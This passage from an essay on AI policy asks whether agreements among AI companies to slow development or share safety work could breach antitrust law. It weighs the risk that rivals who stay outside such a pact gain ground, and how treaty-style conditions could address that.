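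Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing for years to delay pollution-control equipment, so that none would have to install it before the others. The companies settled without admitting it. A joint promise to go slowly can delay safety work as well as dangerous work, and customers may not be able to tell which is being delayed.

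Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce (November 2026), published in *AI & Antitrust*, opposed an exemption but wanted clearer guidance. Guidance would make it safer to share incident reports and tests. It would be better for a legislature to set any limit on capability itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring and the public would have some say in where the limit was.

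### Rivals who do not join

The strongest practical argument against restraint is that it rewards those who refuse it. Suppose the companies in an agreement are eight months ahead of a rival outside it, and the rival keeps working at its old pace. After a six-month pause they would still be two months ahead, but after a year-long pause they would be four months behind a rival that may be less careful than they were. The United States had a mild version of this problem when its limits on encryption exports helped foreign software firms.

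But the rival would probably slow down too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that catching up is easier than leading, because followers can learn from the leader's models or steal them. When the leaders stop, followers have less to copy. Leaders who pause may therefore lose less of their lead than the simple calculation implies, though a well-funded rival could still pass them.

This argument is also stronger against some kinds of restraint than others. Better security, incident reports and emergency shutdowns take away little of a company's lead, and stronger security makes its models harder for outsiders to steal. Companies do not need to wait for China or Meta before adopting these measures. It makes more sense to attach conditions to a long pause or a limit on capability. As in the ozone treaty, the limit could take effect only after companies with most of the world's advanced computing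 power had joined. It could also end if inspectors found that a large outsider had exceeded it. Under those terms no company would be cautious alone, but a single large holdout could prevent the limit from starting unless the others were willing to cut off its access to chips or customers.
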